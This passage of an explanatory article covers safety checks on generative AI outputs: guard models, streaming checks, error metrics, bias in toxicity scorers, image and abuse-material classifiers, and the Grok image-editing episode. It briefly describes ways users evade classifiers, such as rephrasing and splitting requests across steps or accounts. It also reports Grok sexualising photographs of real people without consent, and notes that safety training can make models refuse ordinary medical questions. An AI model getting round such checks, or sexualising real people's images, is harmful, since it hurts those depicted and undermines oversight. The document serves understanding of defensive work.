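# Safety checks on generative AI outputs and user feedback in deployed systems

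## What happens between generation and display

A generative AI system produces new text, images or code in response to a request. Chatbots, the most familiar examples, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge quantities of text how to continue a passage plausibly. The deployer, the company that offers the service to users, usually runs the model's response through other software before displaying it. That software can check the response for harmful content, security flaws, unsupported claims or broken format, and then pass it on, change it or hold it back, so what users see often differs from what the model wrote.

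An output check is any automated test that runs on a response after the model has produced some or all of it. Engineers often call these checks "guardrails". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a catalogue of the controls available on deployed AI services, describes output filtering as a layer between the model and the end user that blocks or modifies content that violates a documented policy.

### One answer, from first token to screen

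Suppose a parent asks a health-information chatbot how much paracetamol to give a feverish four-year-old. The deployer has a rule that no answer may state a dose without the proper context and warnings. (The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Guardrails*, a short guide from Britain's national institute for AI, includes a rule much like this among its examples.)

The system first divides the question into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text so far. Some models also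 generate reasoning tokens, which contain working done before the visible answer and do not appear in it.

A long answer therefore takes a while, and the deployer has to decide what the parent sees in the meantime. By default, the programming interface of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, generates the entire output before sending anything. With streaming, the service instead sends each piece of text as the model produces it. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a joke arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", and so on. Streaming makes a service feel quick, but half a sentence may give little clue to how it will end, and the guide warns developers that partial text is harder to moderate.

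Suppose the model drafts an answer that gives a plausible dose but doesn't mention the child's weight or the daily maximum. An inline check, which a response must pass before the system releases it, tests the draft against the dosage rule and flags it. The flag only indicates that the response may break the policy, and other code decides what to do next. In this case, that code returns the draft to the model with an instruction to add the missing warnings, runs the check again on the second version, and displays that version once it passes.

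The system also writes a log entry, which might hold the question, both drafts, the check's results and the time. Some days later, an analyst searching the logs finds that the check misses doses written in words instead of figures. Analysing logged responses after release is called offline monitoring. The parent may also give explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement such as a thumbs-down or a report. Asking the same question again in different words is implicit feedback, which weakly suggests that the first answer failed. The deployer can use any of this evidence to fix the check or change the model's instructions, and the company that trains the model can use it in training.

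### Why a trained model still needs outside checks

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but this training is not enough on its own, partly because it is shallow. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, current methods change a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. A user who rephrases a forbidden request, breaks it into steps or sets it in a different context may get an answer that the plain request would not have produced. Developers can train the model against each such trick, but this tends to make it overcautious, so that it starts to refuse ordinary medical questions.

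The same question can also get a careful answer on one run and a careless one on the next, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, write the output as *G*(*u*, *r*), where *u* is the prompt and *r* is the seed, the string that fixes the random choices. Testing before launch covers only some prompts and some seeds. If the deployer asks the paracetamol question fifty times and gets fifty good answers, that is decent evidence that bad answers are uncommon, but the next answer could still be bad.

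Innocent requests can also get wrong answers. A model that refused every malicious user would still answer the parent, who means no harm, and might give the wrong number. Questions about elections raise the same difficulty, because the facts may have changed since the model's training ended. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, worked with outside experts during the 2024 US election to understand when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that pointed users to authoritative sources.

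Finally, deployers have their own rules, and one model may serve a bank, a school and a clinic. The Alan Turing Institute gives the examples of a financial adviser that must not offer unauthorised securities advice and a tutor whose answers must suit the pupils' age. A developer could not sensibly train all these rules into a general model, because some would be wrong for other customers.

Who runs the checks depends on the provider, the company that serves the model. In documentation from May 2026, Ansari found four different arrangements:

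- Amazon's cloud service sells a filtering layer that the deployer configures.
- Google lets deployers set the strictness for four categories of harm, and keeps certain other filters, such as the one for child sexual abuse material, out of their control.
- Anthropic enforces its own usage policy on its own servers.
- OpenAI offers a free classifier that the deployer's software has to call.

OpenAI can return moderation scores along with a generated answer, but the model "still generates normally". The scores provide protection only if the deployer reviews them before showing the text and acts on them.

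### Prompts, responses and whole exchanges

A check on the prompt can run before the model generates anything. If it blocks the request, no one has to pay for an answer that won't be shown. Microsoft's hosted service returns an error when it blocks a prompt, and it marks a response that its filter has cut. A prompt check doesn't help with the parent's question, because only the answer is at fault.

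A check on the response tests what the model wrote, whatever the user intended. But a response can be impossible to judge without its prompt. "Yes, you can mix those two" is safe advice about flour and sugar but dangerous advice about bleach and ammonia. A check on the whole exchange therefore takes the prompt and response together, often with earlier turns of the conversation, so it may catch a user who spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking steps. This takes more computing per check, and it still fails when the user spreads the steps over several accounts, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the known ways to evade such classifiers.

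Many of these checks are guard models, separate models trained or instructed to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a written policy. Others are simple pattern-matching rules. Some systems also check the generative model's written reasoning or its internal numerical states during generation.

### Before release and after it

Only an inline check can prevent exposure, but it makes the user wait. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a page of documentation for its guardrail software, describes two modes. In the default mode, every check finishes before the user sees any output. In the streaming mode, the user sees text immediately while the output checks run in parallel, so violating content "may briefly appear" before a check stops it. These parallel checks are not strictly inline, because they can shorten an exposure but cannot prevent one. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior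 to filter content* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, which is the default on Amazon's service. The system holds back one or more chunks of the response and applies the policies to them before sending them on.

The Alan Turing Institute estimates that safety checks add 50 to 200 milliseconds of delay and 20 to 50 per cent to infrastructure costs, depending on how complex the checks are. The delay is hardly noticeable in a written chat but may be unacceptable in an application that has to respond in under a tenth of a second.

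Because no user is waiting for the result, offline monitoring can use slower methods and compare thousands of conversations. Anthropic condenses individual interactions into summaries and analyses those for patterns across an account. This may reveal an automated influence operation even if every message looks ordinary. Offline monitoring can't help a user who has already received a faulty answer. It can only limit repeats of the fault, and only if its alerts reach someone who acts on them.

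Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers an option to retain no customer data. If a deployer chooses that option, any later search depends on the deployer's own records.

Most large developers use both kinds of safeguard on top of training. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, which means placing safeguards at the training, deployment and monitoring stages so that if one fails, it does less damage.

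### What the system can do with a response

After the checks run, the deployer's software has five broad options. It can release the response unchanged, as it does with the great majority of responses. It can edit the response, for instance by deleting a private telephone number or adding a dosage warning. It can replace the response with a fallback, such as a refusal message or an answer from a less capable model. It can withhold the response and end the turn. Or it can escalate the case to a person, who may review the text, contact the user or suspend the account.

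Generation and display can overlap. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documentation tells developers to treat partial text as incomplete and discard it when a classifier declines a request partway through an answer. A second model can often answer instead.

### Counting a check's mistakes

A check can pass a response that breaks the policy or flag one that does not. Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error, but Amer and colleagues prove that it cannot always eliminate them. If a model can produce any finite string, an error-free filter is possible if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on a fixed list of phrases, but not for an idealised ban on false statements or on programs that do something harmful when they run.

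The theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. It also leaves exact enforcement possible in principle when outputs have a maximum length, as those of commercial models do, because a finite list could hold the right verdict on each output. Nobody could compile that list, so in practice the case for a check rests on measured error rates rather than proof. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) calls the assurances of today's layered systems "primarily empirical".

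To measure a check, human reviewers first count the responses that break the policy. They might read 100 responses and find that 10 do. The check then runs on the same 100.

| | Check raises a flag | Check raises no flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of violating responses that the check flags: 8 of 10, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags: 9 of 90, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really break the policy: 8 of 17, or about 47 per cent. The last two are easy to confuse, and they can differ enormously. This check bothers only one in ten of the innocent responses, yet more than half of its flags are wrong, simply because there are so many more innocent responses to begin with. (The rarer the violations,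 the worse this gets.)

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure here. The check is right 89 times out of 100, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 90 times.

F1, a common single score for guard models, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). This check's F1 is 0.59. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so flagging everything, or flagging only the most blatant cases, does not produce a high F1.

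Most checks compute a score and raise a flag when it exceeds a threshold. The filters in Microsoft's *Configure content filters* grade violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, and by default they act from medium upwards. Suppose the deployer of the check in the table lowers its threshold, so that it flags 9 of the 10 violations but also 18 of the 90 acceptable responses. Recall rises to 90 per cent, but the false positive rate doubles to 20 per cent, precision drops to 33 per cent and F1 falls to 0.49. The check is now worse by F1, but F1 doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. The deployer may well prefer the lower threshold if the violation is a dangerous dose for a child and a false positive delays the response by a few seconds while the model redrafts it.

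## Screening text and images for harmful content

A check for harmful content needs a definition of harm, which the deployer or the check's developer normally supplies as a written policy. The policy divides harm into categories, such as violence, self-harm, hate, sexual content and weapons, and states what a response in each category may contain. Policies vary widely in detail. OpenAI's free moderation classifier uses thirteen fixed categories, while *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a rulebook of 46 policies divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories.

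Much of that detail concerns allowed material. Seventeen of the 46 policies cover harmless content, and the other 29 include permitted boundary cases. A history of the gas attacks of the First World War shares much of its vocabulary with instructions for making a chemical weapon. Lenin and colleagues separate the two by how specific the text is, whether a reader could act on it, and its purpose, so historical, clinical or defensive treatment of a dangerous subject can pass. A check trained only on vocabulary will block answers that nurses and security engineers need.

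The safety label applies to the response, not the request. If a user asks how to burn down a building and the model refuses, or explains how investigators trace the cause of a fire, the response is safe even though the request was not. An ordinary question can also get an unsafe response, such as an answer about pesticide toxicity that gives a synthesis route several paragraphs in. Under Lenin and colleagues' rules, a response that begins "I can't help with that" and then gives the procedure is still unsafe.

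Judging responses seems harder than judging prompts. Lenin and colleagues built two small guard models of the same size, one for prompts and one for responses. On WildGuardTest, a public benchmark that labels both, the prompt model scores an F1 of 95.9 and the response model 71.9. Hostile prompts are easy to recognise, but only one in six responses in the benchmark is harmful, and the response model has to pick those out.

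### Four kinds of text check

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much paracetamol endangers the liver. The chatbot gives the threshold, advises urgent treatment for anyone who exceeds it, and explains that a patient may feel well for a day before the damage shows. A clinician would find this answer routine, but someone planning suicide could misuse it.

The simplest check flags any response that contains a word or pattern from a forbidden list. It takes very little computation, and anyone can see why it flagged a response. It suits exact strings, such as slurs on a children's service or the code name of an unreleased product. If "overdose" is on the list, the check flags the nurse's answer and any poisons helpline leaflet that uses the word, but it still misses a dangerous answer that avoids it. Trained models can also flag harmless uses of a word. Lenin and colleagues found that their guard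 model flagged "coke" where it meant the drink and "shoot" where it meant photography.

A toxicity scorer is a classifier that is trained on comments labelled by people and returns a number between 0 and 1. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and which newspapers adopted for their comment sections. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service was free, usually answered within a tenth of a second and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. AI developers used it to remove toxic text from training data, and then to grade the models trained on the filtered data.

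A toxicity scorer would probably give the nurse's answer a score close to zero because it is polite, and would probably do the same for polite instructions for poisoning a relative. Such a scorer is suited to detecting insults and harassment but is nearly useless for detecting dangerous information. Lenin and colleagues' policy has the opposite emphasis and counts a rude response as safe if it gives no dangerous help.

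Perspective's scores are also hard to interpret. Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic, which no real service resembles, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70 per cent chance that a comment is toxic. The system scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which would leave most of a long chatbot answer unexamined. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49 per cent in the number labelled toxic. The ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark also changed.

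Jigsaw will shut down Perspective within weeks. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the final day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found no replacement that both keeps a fixed version and states clearly what it measures. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI may change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name.

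Trained guard models check text against a whole policy instead of for a single quality. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to take a conversation and a list of risk categories and output a verdict on either prompts or responses. WildGuard adds a separate label for refusals. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes and covers 119 languages. Its strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, while its loose mode lets it through.

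A guard model classifies the nurse's question and the answer together, so it can use the clinical framing and the advice to seek treatment. It will probably pass the answer. But if its training data contained few borderline clinical examples, the topic alone may trigger a flag. The deployer can adjust the threshold but can't easily change what the model was trained to classify as harmful. A hospital and a school that use the same model at the same threshold will get the same verdict on this answer, although they may reasonably want different ones.

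The fourth kind of check takes the deployer's policy as input, along with the text to be screened. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two such models, which anyone can download and run. The model reasons about how the policy applies to the text before it gives a label. The hospital could permit toxic thresholds in any answer that directs the patient to treatment, while the school could forbid them altogether. The nurse's answer would then pass at the hospital and fail at the school, correctly under each policy. The deployer can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

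This flexibility suits new or unusual policies, but OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better, and that the reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run easily on all content. OpenAI itself runs smaller classifiers first to choose which content to examine this way. It tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting a text as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger model scored 46.3 per cent and the smaller 43.6 per cent, compared with 43.2 per cent for gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, and 52.2 per cent for the reasoning classifier that OpenAI uses internally. The strict scoring makes these figures look low. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86 per cent of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time.

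The written reasoning helps an auditor only partly, because it can include rules that are not in the policy. Hartmann and colleagues also object that this design lets whoever writes the prompt define harm. If the deployer edits the policy without keeping old versions, this month's flags can no longer be compared with last month's, a problem Perspective also had.

### Which guard is best depends on the test

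Lenin and colleagues list scores for fourteen guards that judge a complete response. The scores come from earlier reports by the developers of Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral. Google developed ShieldGemma, Nvidia developed NemoGuard and Nemotron, the French company Mistral developed Shieldstral, and academic groups developed PolyGuard and OmniGuard. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

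The six benchmarks contain 12,347 responses in total. HarmBench has 400 responses to harmful requests, half of them unsafe. SafeRLHF (5,978 responses) and BeaverTails (3,021) consist of question-and-answer pairs with human safety labels. XSTest-Response has 446 responses, mostly safe, to prompts that only sound dangerous. Aegis 2.0 has 813 responses and follows Nvidia's own list of harms. WildGuardTest has 1,689 responses and mixes ordinary conversations with deliberate attacks.

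| Guard (F1 scores) | Size | Average | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest-Response | WildGuardTest | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 | 83.6 | 86.7 | 69.8 | 86.6 | 92.7 | 79.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | 83.6 | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 78.9 | 86.1 |
| Shieldstral | 3 | 82.5 | 87.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 80.4 | 87.2 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 81.4 | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 75.4 | 83.2 |
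| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 | 81.3 | 85.0 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 76.3 | 84.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 80.9 | 88.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 75.2 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety | 4 | 80.2 | 85.3 | 63.2 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 77.6 | 84.9 |
| OmniGuard | 7 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 64.2 | 83.3 | 85.1 | 72.1 | 85.5 |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 78.1 | 81.4 | 57.6 | 78.5 | 86.2 | 77.5 | 87.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 | 72.9 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 63.4 | 77.9 | 81.9 |
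| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 70.5 | 84.5 | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 68.9 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 65.6 | 62.9 | 52.6 | 67.6 | 83.0 | 52.4 | 74.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 | 62.3 | 60.4 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 86.3 | 49.9 | 70.8 |

The two larger Qwen3Guard models tie for the highest average score with Lenin and colleagues' own HaloGuard 2.0, which checks a response during generation. But the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranks first only on BeaverTails, where it ties with the larger version. The OpenAI model ranks first on HarmBench and WildGuardTest but tenth on Aegis 2.0. PolyGuard-Qwen is fifth on WildGuardTest and last by almost twenty points on XSTest-Response. Llama Guard 3 does fairly well on XSTest-Response but very poorly on SafeRLHF. Model size explains little of this variation, since the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has a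 higher average score than guards many times larger.

Part of the explanation may be that models do better on tests their own developers helped build. NemoGuard does best on Aegis 2.0, which has the same developer and list of harms, and WildGuard does best on XSTest-Response, for which its developers supplied the response labels. This can't explain everything, because WildGuard ranks only ninth on WildGuardTest, which its developers also built. Small samples matter too. XSTest-Response contains about 78 unsafe responses, so the 0.9-point gap there between WildGuard and the OpenAI model amounts to one or two verdicts.

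A guard model's rank can change with the setting the user chooses. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on harmful prompts. In strict mode, the model scores 85.9 on the first Aegis benchmark and 73.0 on ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot. In loose mode, it scores 75.5 and 81.7. Its averages over seven benchmarks are almost the same, at 86.2 in strict mode and 85.9 in loose mode. Kavumba and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks reflect different policies. If so, neither setting is better in general.

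Some of the errors counted against guards come from wrong benchmark labels or differences in policy. While developing HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 cases in which an intermediate version disagreed with the benchmark label. They attributed 66.6 per cent to mistakes by the model, 19.4 per cent to wrong labels, and 18.1 per cent to differences between the benchmark's rules and their own. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some cases had two causes.

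So about a third of the cases were not clear failures of the guard. The people who judged them had built the guard and written the policy, so they may have sided with it. They also reviewed only cases where the guard disagreed with the benchmark label, so the audit could not find wrong labels that the guard matched, and it does not give the benchmarks' overall error rate. Even if the true share of bad labels is half what they found, a lead of a point or two in the table means very little. A deployer would learn more from a few hundred of its own responses, labelled under its own policy, than from the average column.

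### Dialects and languages

Averages can also hide large differences between groups of people. The oldest evidence, reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), concerns toxicity scorers and African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in this dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. Part of the bias comes from the labels in the training data. In a later study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

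Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used model from the makers of Detoxify, still gave African American English toxicity scores that were on average 1.8 times as high as those for standard American English. Its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times as high. Ghimire argues that the threshold causes more of the harm than the score does. Suppose a deployer blocks everything that scores above 0.7. If the average ratio held for a remark that scores 0.4 in standard American English, its equivalent in African American English would score 0.72, so a rule that looks neutral would block only the African American English version.

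Words for identities can have a similar effect. If "gay" appears mostly in abusive training examples, a classifier may learn to treat the word itself as abusive. In Jigsaw's early evaluations, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In a 2021 study of Perspective, many accounts of prominent American drag queens scored as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts. These tools scored text in isolation, and guard models that take in a whole conversation may behave differently. But filtering a model's training data with a biased scorer removes some of these communities' speech, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, and grading the model with the same scorer won't reveal the loss.

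Screening tools generally perform worse outside English. Perspective gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, yet it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Among guard models, WildGuard averages 81.4 on the six English benchmarks but 63.5 on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, and Llama Guard 4 falls from 68.9 to 53.4. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard loses only about five points. These drops may not be due to language alone, because the tests also differ.

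A cleaner comparison comes from Lenin and colleagues, who tested their multilingual guard on the same PolyGuardPrompts conversations in every language. Its F1 was 87.1 in English, 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi. In Hindi, the guard missed 22.2 per cent of harmful responses and flagged 12.8 per cent of acceptable ones, compared with 4.6 and 4.7 per cent in English. Hindi speakers therefore get less protection and more needless blocking, and changing the threshold could only reduce one problem by worsening the other. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but it used exam questions and acknowledges that the results do not directly measure how well the model applies a policy in those languages.

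### Images and video

Hash matching is the standard tool for detecting illegal images that investigators have already identified. Software reduces an image to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of verified child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so the deployer doesn't need to hold the original images. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial service, each match comes with a distance, which measures how much the two images differ. A deployer can accept small distances to catch cropped or compressed copies, but accepting larger distances raises the risk of a false match.

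Hash matching recognises only images that have already been catalogued. Newly generated images almost never have been, so a generative service uses hashes mainly to check what its users upload. It needs a classifier for uncatalogued images, but the obvious training data, real child sexual abuse material, is illegal to possess in most countries. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways around this problem. A developer can work with an organisation that holds such material lawfully, or avoid the material by combining a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combination misses images in which the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit.

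Video checks usually apply the same tools to frames taken at intervals. They can miss a short scene that falls between two of those frames, but checking more frames takes more computation.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for new abuse images, free to approved organisations. It built the tool with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main American reporting system. The classifier also estimates whether an image is AI-generated. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that applicants must have a way to review and report flagged images. ROOST offers free software for both tasks.

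According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the new classifier flagged 48 per cent fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool in OpenAI's evaluation on user-uploaded images, while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 100 images and 20 were abusive, the new one would flag 52 and still find about 20. The people who review flagged images would be spared nearly half of them, and precision would rise from 20 to about 38 per cent.

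Early partners also reported results. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the tool detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures cannot be ranked against each other because the first measures precision, the second depends on the company's own rules for bans, and the third measures recall.

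OpenAI also published the classifier's error rates for different groups, which developers of such tools have rarely done. The main signal caught about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups reported. The classifier thus misses abuse of one group's children more often, whereas the toxicity scorers' main fault was to flag one group's harmless speech too often. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praise the disclosure and call for OpenAI to investigate the cause of the disparity. Competing classifiers may be better or worse, but outsiders can't tell without published figures.

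A service that generates images can screen for harmful content at several points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes text classifiers that can block a request before ChatGPT's image tool starts generating. A separate model that reasons about written policies then checks the request and any uploaded picture, and checks the finished image before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested these layers with prompts that it had designed to produce forbidden images:

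| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In thinking mode, the system reasons about the request before it draws, and it has learned to turn many forbidden requests into harmless pictures. Violations are much rarer as a result, but the checks catch a smaller share of them, perhaps because those that remain are less blatant. These differences are not visible in OpenAI's summary figure, a safe outcome for about 99 per cent of images in both modes, because it includes all the images that never broke the policy. Another model, run ten times on each image, decided which images did break it, so any violation it failed to recognise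 would count as safe.

An image check must also cover any text in the picture. OpenAI asked the model for images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous biological substances, and an expert judged a few of them accurate enough to be useful. OpenAI then wrote an image-specific version of its biological-risk policy.

### Likeness, age and the Grok episode

Some images are harmful because of who is in them, which may be impossible to establish from the image alone. A generated beach picture of an invented adult can look much the same as an altered photograph of a real colleague. An uploaded photograph or a name in the prompt is a strong sign that the person is real. Software can also compare a generated face with those of well-known people, but it can't identify a private person whose face is in no database. The image also doesn't show whether the person consented, so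 the safest rule for a deployer is to refuse sexualised edits of any photograph of a person.

Age is also uncertain, because software can estimate only apparent age, and many seventeen-year-olds look twenty. If the check allows sexual content whenever the estimate exceeds eighteen, it will allow many images of people who would look under eighteen to a human reviewer. A cautious deployer sets the threshold well above eighteen and accepts that the check will block some images of young adults.

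Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X, showed what can happen when such checks are absent or weak. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users asked it to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the original photograph. A detector for nudity alone would have passed many of these images because the people in them were not nude. The system needed a rule against sexualising real people, applied first to the uploaded photograph and the request together, and then to the finished image.

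X first responded on 9 January by allowing only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's replies. Fewer people could then make such images, but the images were no less harmful. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok's account on the network to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened its own proceedings later that month.

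Reuters then tested the new restrictions. Its reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot, and often told it that the person pictured had not consented. Reuters reported in February that Grok's public account was producing fewer sexualised images, but that the chatbot still sexualised the reporters' photographs in most tests.

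## Checking a response while it is streamed

The guard models compared above classify a finished response. If the service streams its answers, the user has already seen the whole response before the guard classifies it. A streaming check has to work on a prefix, the part of the response generated so far, without the tokens that come next. *FreoStream* (2026) describes this as a general limit of streaming guards.

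Lenin and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which may continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. An answer that opens with "Many people mix bleach and ammonia to get a stronger cleaner" seems dangerous until the next sentence warns that the mixture gives off toxic gas. Unlike a check on a finished response, a streaming check can therefore stop an answer that would have turned out harmless, or detect a harmful one only after the user has seen the harmful part.

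Some rules can only be applied to a complete answer. The dosage rule in the paracetamol example requires certain warnings, and any that are missing from a partial answer may still appear later.

### Delay and exposure

The deployer has to choose how much text to check at a time, and whether to hold that text back until it passes. Suppose a model writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second, which takes 12 seconds. The first 299 tokens are harmless and the rest are harmful. For simplicity, assume that each check is instant and flags the first piece of text that contains any harmful tokens.

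The table compares four piece sizes. The 200-token chunk comes from a sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a guide to the company's guardrail software. The single-token check raises a flag only after two harmful tokens in a row.

| Text checked at a time | Held until checked? | First text appears after | Harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Yes | 12 seconds | 0 |
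| Whole response | No | 0.02 seconds | 301 |
| Chunk of 200 tokens | Yes | 4 seconds | 0 |
| Chunk of 200 tokens | No | 0.02 seconds | 101 |
| Sentence of 24 tokens | Yes | 0.48 seconds | 0 |
| Sentence of 24 tokens | No | 0.02 seconds | 13 |
| Single token | Yes | 0.04 seconds | 0 |
| Single token | No | 0.02 seconds | 2 |

Token 300 falls in the second 200-token chunk, which is complete after eight seconds. If the system holds chunks back, the user waits four seconds for the first 200 tokens and never sees the rest. If it doesn't, the user has seen tokens 300 to 400, or about 75 words of harmful text, by the time the check flags the chunk.

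On these figures, the best option is to check each token and hold it briefly. But real checks make mistakes, and a decision made earlier is based on less evidence. Holding text back guarantees only that it has been checked before the user sees it. If a sentence-level check misses the first harmful sentence and flags the second, the user sees 13 harmful tokens even though the system held every sentence.

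A deployer could run an ordinary guard model repeatedly on the growing response, but this is wasteful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a simulation in which the guard received the whole response so far after every 32 tokens. For the 600-token answer, the guard would run 19 times and process about 6,000 tokens, ten times the length of the answer.

Checking a response while it is streamed can also be inaccurate. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several guards on growing prefixes of responses from StreamSafe, their own test set, which includes models' written reasoning as well as their answers. The full-response version of Qwen3Guard flagged 45 per cent of the safe responses at some point, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59 per cent. A version of Qwen3Guard that its developers trained for streaming flagged 13 per cent.

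A streaming check can match a buffered one exactly if the rule is simple enough. If a policy forbids particular text patterns, software can track a partial match and hold back the chunk that would complete it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) shows that the two checks are equivalent for one narrow, declared text policy. The method can't recognise paraphrases or account for context, so broader policies still need a trained guard.

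### How HaloGuard 2.0 decides when to stop

Lenin and colleagues built HaloGuard 2.0, a guard with 0.8 billion parameters. After each response token *t*, it computes a score *p*(*t*), the probability that the response so far is unsafe, given the prompt. It uses the prompt only as context and doesn't score it. The guard updates its stored state with each new token, so it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text.

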